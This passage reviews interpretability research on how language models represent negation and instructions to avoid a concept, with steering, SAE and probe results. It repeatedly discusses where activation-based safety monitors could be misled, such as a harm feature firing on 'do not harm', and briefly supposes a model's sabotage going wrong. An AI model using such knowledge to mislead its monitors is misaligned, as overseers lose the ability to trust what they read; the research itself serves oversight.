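Yoon and colleagues looked inside four chat models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They focused on cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the negation again reached the last token indirectly, through the words "the capital of". The researchers measured each path by patching in activations from the paired question and recording how far this shifted the balance between the old answer and the new one. The direct path from "not" to the last token shifted it by only 1.3%. The path from "not"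 to "the capital of" shifted it by up to 15.1%, in layers 8–11, and the path from those words to the last token by up to 21.9%, in layers 22–25.

At the last token, where the model answers, adding "not" changed the activation in much the same way whatever the question was about. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between the change in one prompt and the mean change was 0.853, where 1 means identical directions. Yoon and colleagues call the mean change the negation signal. When they subtracted this direction from the activation in Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

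The effect was much weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting the signal at one fixed layer raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen 3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B it barely changed the share (19.6% to 19.7%), and other layers gave only modest effects. This experiment is too limited to show how general such a direction is or what steering with it can do.

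The signal is nearly the same for every question, so it cannot contain "Paris". Yoon and colleagues describe how later layers supply the new answer. Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", so the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly. In one head in layer 31, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which supports cities in general. Feed-forward neurons then favour particular cities, and these tend to be the same few whichever city the model should exclude. This works well unless the favourite is the excluded city, and models did repeat the excluded answer more often in that case.

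These neurons shift the balance toward an alternative mainly by making the original answer less likely, so describing them as promoting the alternative is a little misleading. When the researchers doubled the neurons' reaction to "not", the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. These components are only part of the mechanism. Resetting five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values without "not" moved the balance between the answers 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for random components.

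To find the combined effect of these changes, Yoon and colleagues looked for two small sets of directions in the activation at the last token. Swapping activations between questions along one set changes the kind of answer the model gives, such as a city or a sport. Swapping along the other changes its preference within a category, such as from Madrid to Paris. They found both sets using questions without "not", then compared each question with its negated version. Negation left the activation largely unchanged along the category directions but moved it along the preference directions. Within a category, negation tended to move the activation towards the answer the model gave most often under negation, even when the original answers differed.

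When models failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. Attention to words like "Spain" in the layer 31 head, for example, fell only to 17.2%. When the researchers strengthened the reactions of selected heads and neurons, about 42% of the repeated answers changed. They also trained Gemma 3 12B to exaggerate its own reaction to "not". The share of answers it changed rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five. The weakness is therefore fixable, but this result only mildly supports their diagnosis, because ordinary training on alternative answers raised the share just as much, though it made the model reuse a small set of answers.

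### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both teams found that models suppress the original answer and promote something else. They differ on which effect matters more and on how closely the promoted content depends on the negated concept. In Zhou and colleagues' account, "solid" comes from "not gas", whereas in Yoon and colleagues' account, "Paris" comes mostly from the question being about cities.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. "Not gas" leaves natural alternatives with their own names, "solid" and "liquid", whereas every city other than Madrid fits "not the capital of Spain" equally well, so a stock answer is enough. The number of answers to rule out also differs. Suppressing "Madrid" is enough to answer Yoon and colleagues' question, but suppressing "frog" would still leave "toad" and "newt" as candidates for an animal that is not an amphibian. A model may therefore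 use an opposite when one is available and otherwise rely on suppressing a single answer, though neither study tests this directly.

The studies also differ in their methods and models. Zhou and colleagues counted the words that attention promotes in models without chat training, while Yoon and colleagues measured changes in attention and in individual neurons in chat-trained models. Both teams studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but removing Yoon and colleagues' signal had little effect in that model. Finding out how much the tasks matter would require running both sets of questions through the same model and applying both sets of methods.

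The two explanations of failure are easier to reconcile. A model repeats its original answer when the support for that answer outweighs the correction, whether because shortcut heads add too much support or because the correction is too small. Yoon and colleagues found no sign, in any of the four models, that the heads that retrieve the original answer supported it more strongly in failed cases. This suggests that the correction varies more than the retrieval. But they tested only a few selected heads, so their result doesn't rule out Zhou and colleagues' shortcuts.

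### How people process "not"

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. A reader of "not good" may first represent "good" and then revise it, or "not" may shape the meaning from the start. A 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues, which Ettinger describes, fits the first view. It measured a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits its context. By this measure, "bird" fit better than "tree" after "A robin is not a", just as it did after "A robin is a". BERT made the same mistake, which people avoid when they have more time.

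In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked how people process negation over time. In one experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "really not good" and moved a mouse cursor to show each phrase's meaning on a scale, such as "bad" to "good". When the adjective was negated, the cursor first drifted towards the adjective's own side, between about 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From about 700 milliseconds it moved towards the opposite side, but it stopped closer to the middle for a phrase like "not good" than for "bad". A second group of 55 people showed the same pattern.

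In another experiment, the researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 26 people. They trained classifiers to tell adjectives like "bad" from adjectives like "good" in affirmative phrases, then applied them to negated ones. The classifiers still tended to identify the adjective in "not good" as "good", whereas they should have answered "bad" if the brain represented "not good" as "bad". In a related analysis, the adjectives were harder to tell apart in negated phrases than in affirmative ones, though only between 130 and 190 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the representation of an adjective rather than inverting it. They suggest that the brain does this by suppression, because negated phrases also increased a type of brain activity associated with holding back movements.

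This result may partly reflect the reader seeing the same word each time. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, point out that responses to "good" should be similar in any phrase for this reason. In their view, the interesting finding is that "not" makes a measurable difference at all. The experiments used only adjectives that vary by degree, such as "bad" and "good". Negation may work differently for pairs like "dead" and "alive", which have no middle ground.

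Zhou and colleagues cite this study in support of construction, but its brain recordings are better evidence for weakening. The cursor's later movement towards the opposite meaning fits construction somewhat better, although the cursor never reached that meaning. Yoon and colleagues instead contrast people with models. On their reading of the psychological literature, people retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude, whereas models retrieve the original answer less and turn to a favourite answer. But they did not give people the questions they gave the models, so the contrast compares different tasks.

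The brain recordings measure activity as someone reads the negated word. The closest counterpart in a model is the activation at the token "amphibian", which probably still represents the concept alongside information about "not". Yoon and colleagues' account concerns the last token, where the model is already computing its answer. People and models could differ in how they produce an answer and still process the negated word similarly.

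### What a reader of features would see

For someone reading features, "not X" has no single appearance. What is active depends on the layer and the token. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence suggests roughly this:

| Token | Layers (of 32) | What the activation probably contains |
|---|---|---|
| "amphibian" | Before about layer 4 | "Amphibian", with "not" still arriving |
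| "amphibian" | From about layer 4 | "Amphibian" together with information about "not" |
| Last token | Around layer 14 | Alternatives to amphibians, and sometimes active suppression of amphibians |
| Last token | From about layer 17 | Competing support for "dog" and "frog" |

The first two rows are partly inference, because neither study measured an SAE feature for the negated concept at its own token. If those rows are right, a log that pools features over the whole prompt would list "amphibian" for both the negated and the affirmative prompt. A log of only the last token of the negated prompt might list "mammal" and leave out "amphibian". Both logs would be accurate, but an observer could draw opposite conclusions from them.

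Suppression is especially easy to miss because SAE coefficients can't go below zero, so a concept that the model has actively pushed down can look the same as one that never came up. A favoured alternative is also hard to interpret. If the log contains "city" and "Paris", those entries don't show that the model was avoiding "Madrid". An observer would also need the negation signal and would have to know what it applied to.

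For a safety monitor, this means "harm" might be active where a model processes "do not harm the workers" and inactive where it selects an action. This is still a guess, because the experiments used factual statements and questions, and instructions to avoid something may work differently. A reading from the middle layers could also be too reassuring, because later layers can still override the "not".

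## Whether negation has a direction or feature of its own

A harm feature may be equally active in "harm the workers" and "do not harm the workers". An observer could still tell the two apart if the "not" had a direction or feature of its own. Recent experiments suggest that it does, at least in simple sentences. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that features don't distinguish affirmed concepts from negated ones.

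### Adding and removing "not"

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) looked for a negation direction in six open chat models while the models translated sentences. They built 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The sentences in a pair differ only in the negation, as in "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The grammar of negation varies between the languages. For example, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, whereas Vietnamese puts one word before it.

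For each model and language, the negation direction is the average difference over 150 pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{neg}}$ is the activation at the word that "not" applies to ("finish" in the example), and $h_i^{\text{pos}}$ is the activation at the same word in the affirmative sentence.

The researchers then steered each model by adding $\alpha d$ to the activations in one layer, at every token of the sentence it was translating. A positive $\alpha$ should negate an affirmative sentence, and a negative $\alpha$ should make a negated sentence affirmative. They counted a translation as successful only if it changed polarity, stayed in the right language, was not garbled and otherwise kept its content. The test used 100 new pairs per language, with different verbs and adjectives. The table gives rounded percentages,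 first for affirmative sentences that became negated and then for negated sentences that became affirmative.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
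| Qwen 3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

A typical random vector of the same length never added a negation, and random vectors removed one in at most 8% of cases. The direction therefore has a specific effect on polarity. But the magnitude of $\alpha$ was always 2, 4 or 6, so the intervention moved the activations at least twice as far as "not" does on average.

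A direction computed from English sentences also worked in the other languages. Across the six models and four languages, it added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%. In the three models tested further, it worked about as well in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The directions from different languages were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. In two of the Gemma models, the similarity was at first about 0.96, because one of the thousands of numbers in the activation made up most of each direction's length. Setting that number to zero lowered the similarity to about 0.65 and hardly changed the effect on translations.

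The effect is much stronger than the one Yoon and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting their negation signal barely changed the model's answers. They subtracted it at the last token, whereas Nguyen and colleagues changed the model's input sentence. By the last token, "not" may already have altered parts of the activation that the subtraction leaves unchanged. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is tentative.

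### A single feature for negation

SAEs were available for three of the models. Nguyen and colleagues ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on negated English sentences than on affirmative ones, then steered with the top ten in each of a few promising layers. Most of these features had little effect, but every model had at least one that could reverse polarity by itself. The table describes the feature they chose in each model and again gives the rates for adding and removing negation.

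| Model and feature | Where the feature is active | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, feature 331 | On the negation word | 96 / 91 | 91 / 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 12611 | On other tokens in a negated context | 84 / 91 | 72 / 57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, feature 43677 | On both | 97 / 95 | 93 / 94 |

The three features would look different in a log of activations. In 150 negated English sentences, the Gemma feature was active on every "not" and "cannot". The Llama feature was often active only later in the sentence. For example, it was active on 83 full stops in the negated sentences and on none in the affirmative ones. An observer who checked only the negated verb would often miss the Llama feature.

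The features are also imperfect detectors of negation. In Chinese, the Gemma feature was active 41 times on a word meaning "very" in affirmative sentences, where it appears in the position of a negation word. These counts include weak activations, so a threshold might remove some of the errors. The Llama feature was rarely active on Vietnamese sentences, yet adding its direction still negated 72% of the translations, so a feature that can control negation does not always detect it.

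For a monitor, reading polarity matters more than controlling it, and reading is easier. Linear probes on the full activations identified polarity perfectly in the middle layers and worked over a wider range of layers than steering did. The steering results add evidence that the models use this information.

### Why an SAE may split or lose an opposite

The search above ranked features by how much more active they were on negated sentences, so it could find only features for negation. It could not show whether an SAE also has a feature for affirmation, and the same question matters for any concept with an opposite.

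Suppose a model stores "man" and "woman" at opposite ends of one direction $u$, so that "man" adds $2u$ to the activation and "woman" adds $-2u$. A standard SAE cannot represent both with one feature, because its coefficients cannot be negative. As Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) explain in *AbsTopK*, the SAE must either learn a second feature with direction $-u$ or lose one side. If it loses the "woman" side, the "man" feature is zero for a sentence about a woman, just as it is for a sentence about a valve.

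Which of these happens probably depends on how often the concept comes up. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves a simplified case with a single direction. The best SAE for that case has one feature if the value along the direction is usually zero, and two opposite features if it usually is not. This suggests that a concept few texts involve, such as harm, is less likely to get a pair of opposite features.

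Zhu and colleagues propose letting the coefficients be negative. A common type of SAE, TopK, computes a candidate coefficient for every feature and keeps the $k$ largest. Their variant, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, along with their signs. If the candidates are 0.9, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, whereas AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −0.8. In one of their AbsTopK SAEs, a single feature had a positive coefficient on "man" and a negative one on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

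They compared AbsTopK with two standard SAEs in eight layers from four small models. It did best in all eight on a test of removing unwanted associations, such as the one between gender and profession. On a test of classifying texts from a few features, it came first in six layers and last in two. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows up with a related design that learns separate thresholds for positive and negative values. The paper also notes that splitting an axis doubles the number of features needed to cover it.

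An SAE with signed coefficients would not necessarily represent "do not harm the workers" as a negative amount of harm. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their features encode a concept's negation as well as its presence, but "woman" is the opposite of "man" rather than its negation, and none of their benchmark tasks compares negated with affirmative sentences. If a model stores "not an amphibian" as "amphibian" plus "not", as Zhou and colleagues think plausible, a signed SAE would still give "amphibian" a positive coefficient. A signed SAE would be more useful in later layers, where the model may actively suppress a concept. Even there, a negative coefficient for harm would describe the activation and would differ from the negative weight $w$ that makes an agent avoid harm.

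### What truth directions show about "not"

Researchers had noticed, before anyone steered with a negation direction, that "not" disrupts attempts to detect truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, for statements about which country a city is in and for their negations. In the early layers of LLaMA-2 13B, the two directions were opposite. In later layers they were at right angles, and finally they pointed the same way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may at first represent something like a close association between two things. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true.

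Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the pattern with two directions:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $a$ is the activation for a statement, $\tau$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and $p$ is $+1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. The term $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, so it includes any constant effect of the "not". Nguyen and colleagues measured roughly this constant effect.

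| Statement | Along $t_G$ ($\tau$) | Along $t_P$ ($\tau p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 |

A statement and its negation have the same value along $t_P$, so a probe that relies mainly on this direction cannot tell them apart. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, and on negated statements the $t_P$ part pushes its output toward the wrong answer. The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier using both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

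Later studies suggest that this blindness depends heavily on the layer and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements (0.5 is chance), so they consistently reversed true and false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern is a stage in the model's processing.

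The size of the model seems to matter too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a direction computed from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction computed from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on negated statements for all six topics tested in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but for none of them in Llama 2 7B. A probe can beat chance without being accurate, but *Social Priors* (2026) reports perfect scores within each polarity for a general truth direction in Qwen 3 32B, computed from both kinds of statement.

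Some earlier failures may reflect the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that used only the words. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the word-based classifier scored 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller. On the same test, the probes scored 0.07 for the 13B model and 0.55 for the 70B model.

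A probe for harm could have the same weakness. If researchers train it only on affirmative descriptions of harm and apply it in an early layer, it may detect that a text connects an action with an injury even when the text denies the connection. Testing the probe on negated examples and at several layers would reveal the problem.

### Which concept the "not" applies to

These findings help an observer who is trying to infer goals from feature activations. If the log for "The leak did not harm the workers" contains both a harm feature and a negation feature, the observer can reasonably infer that the sentence denies harm, which the harm feature alone does not show.

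The inference is less secure when a sentence contains several concepts. In "The contractor did not report the leak that injured two workers", the "not" applies to the reporting, and the injuries did happen. A log that lists "report", "injury" and "negation" does not show which concept is negated, just as {avoid, help, harm} does not show what to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues did not have to solve this problem because most of their sentences had a single clause, and when they tested 216 longer sentences from an existing translation dataset, they marked the main clause in advance and steered only there.

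Some language models keep track of which event a negation belongs to. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models one or three statements and asked whether a further claim was true, false or impossible to determine. For example, given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is impossible to determine. Of seven models, three scored above 85% on all the tests, and the other four scored below 60% when the events did not match.

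Doan and colleagues examined two of the successful models, Qwen 3 8B and Phi-4 Mini, more closely. Each prompt now had one statement about the same event as the claim and two about other events. Adding or removing "not" changed the balance between "true" and "false" far more in the relevant statement than in an irrelevant one, by a factor of 37 in Qwen and 15 in Phi. A model that merely registered a "not" somewhere in the prompt would not show this difference.

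They then searched the activations for small sets of directions whose values they could swap between prompts. One set determined whether the two events matched, and another whether their polarities agreed. Swapping the second set reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases when the events matched. In Qwen, the polarity of the claim by itself was easy to find at the claim's last token, where swapping it worked in 88.1% of cases on the hardest check. At the token where the model answers, swapping it worked in only 13.3%. Someone who looks only at that token could learn that the statement and the claim disagree without learning which one is negated.

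Both models therefore have some of the information that a list of features leaves out. But Doan and colleagues used short sentences in which a person does something to an object or visits a place, and at most one statement matched the claim. Their results do not show that the same directions could be used to identify what is negated in a long plan, or in a single clause where "not" could apply to several things.

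### Avoiding something without saying "not"

People often describe avoidance with "prevent", "refrain from" or "protect from", none of which contains a "not". Nguyen and colleagues extracted their directions only from sentences with an explicit negation word and left prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" and "lack" to future work.

The models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence with an English antonym, such as "unwilling" or "unclear". The researchers found 44 examples across the six models, and subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them. For instance, "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" became "We want to participate in the discussion". The direction therefore does more than make a model print the word "not". But the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negation word, and the antonym appeared only in the translation,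 so the experiment does not show whether the direction is active when a model reads "unwilling".

Doan and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found their polarity directions using sentences with "did not", then applied them to sentences with "failed to". Swapping still had the predicted effect in at least 98.3% of cases. But they acknowledge that when the events match, they cannot distinguish agreement between polarities from the decision to answer "true" or "false". The swap may therefore have changed the model's answer without changing its representation of "failed to".

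Finding the negation would not be enough to interpret a clause with "prevent". "Prevent the leak" opposes the leak without any negation, and negating it, as in "do not prevent the leak", allows the leak. An observer has to combine the polarity of the clause with the meaning of the verb.

A model translating "I will not harm anyone" has to represent the "not", whatever its aims are. The relevant directions may also change with the task. When Poulis and colleagues asked a model to judge whether simple factual statements were correct, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found for the same statements without the question. A negation direction found during translation may therefore be the wrong one to read while a model is choosing a plan. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Doan and colleagues gave a model something to pursue or avoid, so their results do not show what happens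 to the negation direction when a model rejects a plan because it would cause harm.

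## What an instruction to avoid a concept does to its activation and to the output

In the negation experiments, models completed, translated or judged short sentences. By contrast, a model told "do not mention the leak" has to follow that instruction while doing something else, perhaps for several pages. The instruction can change how active the concept is while the model works, whether the concept appears in the output, or both. For example, a model summarising a plant's safety record could leave out the word "leak" but still represent the leak internally while writing every sentence.

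In nearly all the experiments on this, researchers tell a model not to think about something or not to say it. Safety instructions more often forbid causing something, and a model that must not cause a leak still has good reason to think about leaks. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a model's goals.

### Telling Claude not to think about aquariums

Lindsey tested whether an instruction can change a concept's activation while the output stays the same. A Claude model was told to copy out a sentence and, while doing so, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at each token of the copied sentence and the concept vector for "aquariums", using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline. The model wrote the same sentence in both cases, so the sentence could not explain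 any difference.

In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the similarity was high at some tokens when the model was told to think about aquariums, but only slightly above zero when it was told not to. Results varied a lot across 16 randomly chosen examples, and the similarity tended to rise in short spikes, with no obvious pattern in where they fell. On average it was higher under "think" than under "don't think", but it was often above the baseline even under "don't think".

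Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. In all nine, the concept's average activation was higher under "think" than under "don't think", and in most it stayed above the baseline under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the last ones. It was typically larger in the older, less capable models, so newer models are not simply better at keeping a forbidden concept out of their activations.

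Newer models differ from older ones in the final layer. In Opus 4.1, the similarity had fallen back to the baseline by that layer, even under the "think" instruction, whereas in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Lindsey suggests that the older models were closer to saying the word, while the newer ones represented it silently. Someone looking only at the last layer of Opus 4.1 would miss a concept the model had been told to think about.

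The difference between "think" and "don't think" could come from the instruction or simply from the word "don't". Lindsey checked this with other pairs of prompts.

| What the prompt varies | Gap in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| "Think about aquariums" or "don't think about aquariums" | Clear |
| A positive or negative incentive for the model to think about aquariums | About as clear |
| "There is such thing as aquariums" or "there is no such thing" | Much weaker or absent |
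| "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" | Much weaker or absent |
| Reward or punishment for the model if the *user* thinks about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |

A "no" or "don't" near the word therefore did little to the concept's activation. This fits the account in which a negated concept stays active at its own token and the "not" adds something to it. An instruction or incentive about the model's own thinking did lower the activation.

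The incentive prompts can discourage a concept without using "not", by threatening punishment. Activation tracked whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged the concept more closely than whether its wording was positive or negative. This is some evidence that activation strength can reflect whether an instruction is to pursue or avoid a concept. But the incentives rewarded the model for representing aquariums rather than for bringing any about. Lindsey also used only a few prompt templates and expects the results to depend on their wording.

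### How much comes from mentioning the word at all

All of Lindsey's prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the experiment does not show how active the concept would be if the word were mentioned without an instruction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes this comparison, but uses the J-lens instead of concept vectors.

In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the J-lens list in several layers. In the last few layers, the list switched to the letters the model was about to write. When the model was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the list contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

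The researchers ran many such trials and counted those in which the target word topped the list at any layer and any token of the copied text. They used five to eight phrasings of each type of instruction.

| Type of prompt | Example | How often the target reached the top |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | | Almost never |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Most often |
| Mention | Names X and asks for nothing | On most trials, a little less than focus |
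| Ban | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below mention, but above zero |

This ranking held for thinking of an item from a category and for mental arithmetic. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, gave a different and less stable pattern. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers at the top of the list ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the counting instruction.

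The ban and the mention gave about the same reading, which is an important result for a monitor. The mildest wording, which called the concept irrelevant, lowered the reading most. So the reading seems to depend more on how relevant the prompt makes a concept than on whether the prompt asks for the concept or forbids it.

Lindsey found a clearer difference between "think" and "don't think" instructions than the J-lens researchers did. The reason may partly be that Lindsey averaged over tokens, while the J-lens researchers counted a trial if the word reached the top at least once. Suppose a reading is 0.4 at five of ten tokens under "think" and at one of ten under "don't think", and zero elsewhere. The averages are 0.20 and 0.04, but both peaks are 0.4. An alarm triggered by the peak reading would treat the two cases alike, although the model represented the concept at only a fifth as many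 tokens under "don't think".

Another experiment in the paper helps distinguish a concept that an instruction brings to mind from one that is in the text. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for each property that excluded the part of the activation the J-lens reads. The probe's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline under the instruction, but moved by three to six when the text really had the property. Someone using both measures could therefore tell whether a model was reading Python or had only been asked to imagine it, but not whether the model favoured Python.

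### White bears in people and in models

In a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. When the experimenters later invited them to think of it, they did so more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start. This gives two predictions for a language model. The weaker one is that telling the model to avoid a concept leaves the concept more active than not mentioning it. The stronger one is that telling the model to avoid a concept makes it more active than asking the model to use it.

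Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested both, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 136 short requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment", related to 17 concepts, and added nothing, an instruction to include a white bear, or "Do not mention white bear." For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer to score its presence from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

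The weaker prediction held, but the stronger one generally did not. The probes' readings were highest for prompts requesting the concept, lower for prompts banning it, and much lower for prompts that didn't mention it. Compared with not mentioning the concept, banning it raised the reading by up to 0.63 averaged over all tokens, and by up to 0.28 at the last token, in layer 3. The ban's effect at the last token shrank in deeper layers, whereas the last-token reading stayed high in those layers when the prompt requested the concept.

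The figure of 0.63 is not very surprising, since the average includes the words "white bear" in the instruction. The reading at the last token is a better guide to what the model does with those words. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried banning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear, and the readings still rose, by up to about 0.5 in each of Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. This shows that the probes detect more than the exact words. But the description still refers to white bears, so the test does not separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of referring to it. The J-lens results suggest that referring to it accounts for most of the effect.

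In Ramnauth and Scassellati's tests, Llama named the concept in 48.3% of outputs when asked for it, 10.0% when given no instruction about it, and none when forbidden to use it. The zero may not be reliable, because they also say they exclude outputs containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of bans. Outputs under a ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs with no instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity score.

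The paper treats this closeness as leakage, which is reasonable for white bears but less so for harm. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Advice on preventing self-harm is necessarily close in meaning to self-harm, so measuring closeness alone could misclassify a protective answer as leakage.

### Other words that appear with a ban

The J-lens study offers one way around the problem by looking for traces that a ban may leave other than the strength of the concept. The study told Sonnet 4.5 to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. Thirty of the concepts were famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The study repeated this with the base model, the version from before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. It recorded whether certain words reached the top five of the J-lens list at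 any token of the copied sentence.

| Word in the top five | "Think about X" (both versions) | "Don't think about X", base model | "Don't think about X", trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself | Nearly every trial | Nearly every trial | Nearly every trial |
| A word beginning with "fail" | Never | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | Never | 30% | 82% |

An observer could infer almost nothing from the presence of X alone about which instruction the model received, but could usually tell from the whole list of words that the concept was forbidden. The accompanying words are therefore better evidence against the underdetermination argument than any difference in strength.

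The researchers tentatively suggest that the assistant registers its own failure to suppress the thought. They acknowledge that the words might instead be a reaction to the ban, whether or not the ban fails. An observer could tell the two instructions apart under either explanation.

It is less clear that such words would help distinguish pursuing harm from avoiding it. They appeared when a model was failing to obey an instruction about its own thoughts. A model that considers a leak in order to prevent one is not failing, so there is no particular reason to expect "damn". A model whose sabotage was going wrong might well have "harm" and "fail" on its list. If several concepts were active, the observer would again have to work out which one "fail" applied to.

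### Representing a concept in order to avoid it

The remaining activation may be a side effect of reading the word, or it may be something the model needs. Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports the second possibility. The prompts described a concept without naming it, for example by listing croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one version the model had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. The researchers kept the 63 descriptions for which the model reliably succeeded at both tasks.

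They then removed the J-lens direction for the implied concept ("France" in the example) from the model's activations. Removing it in late layers (75% to 92% of the way through the model) made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. These layers seem to hold what the model is about to say.

Removing it earlier, between 38% and 54% of the way through, left the model able to name France when asked to, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it had to name some other country. The researchers had selected prompts on which the model rarely failed, so almost any disturbance might have increased its failures. To check for this, they also removed the direction for another concept of the same kind, by an equal amount, and this had a significantly smaller effect.

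So the model was using its representation of France to avoid saying "France". This directly supports the first step of the underdetermination argument, that avoiding X requires representing X, at least when X is a word. A strong reading for a forbidden concept is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble, and in the early part of this range, a weak reading might be more worrying. The late layers are a better place to look for signs that the answer is about to break the rule.

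### How often banned words appear

Whether a model follows an instruction not to use a word depends heavily on how likely it would otherwise be to use it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model had to answer in exactly one English word. Rana measured the probability $P_0$ of the natural answer, then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

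| Probability of the word without a ban ($P_0$) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

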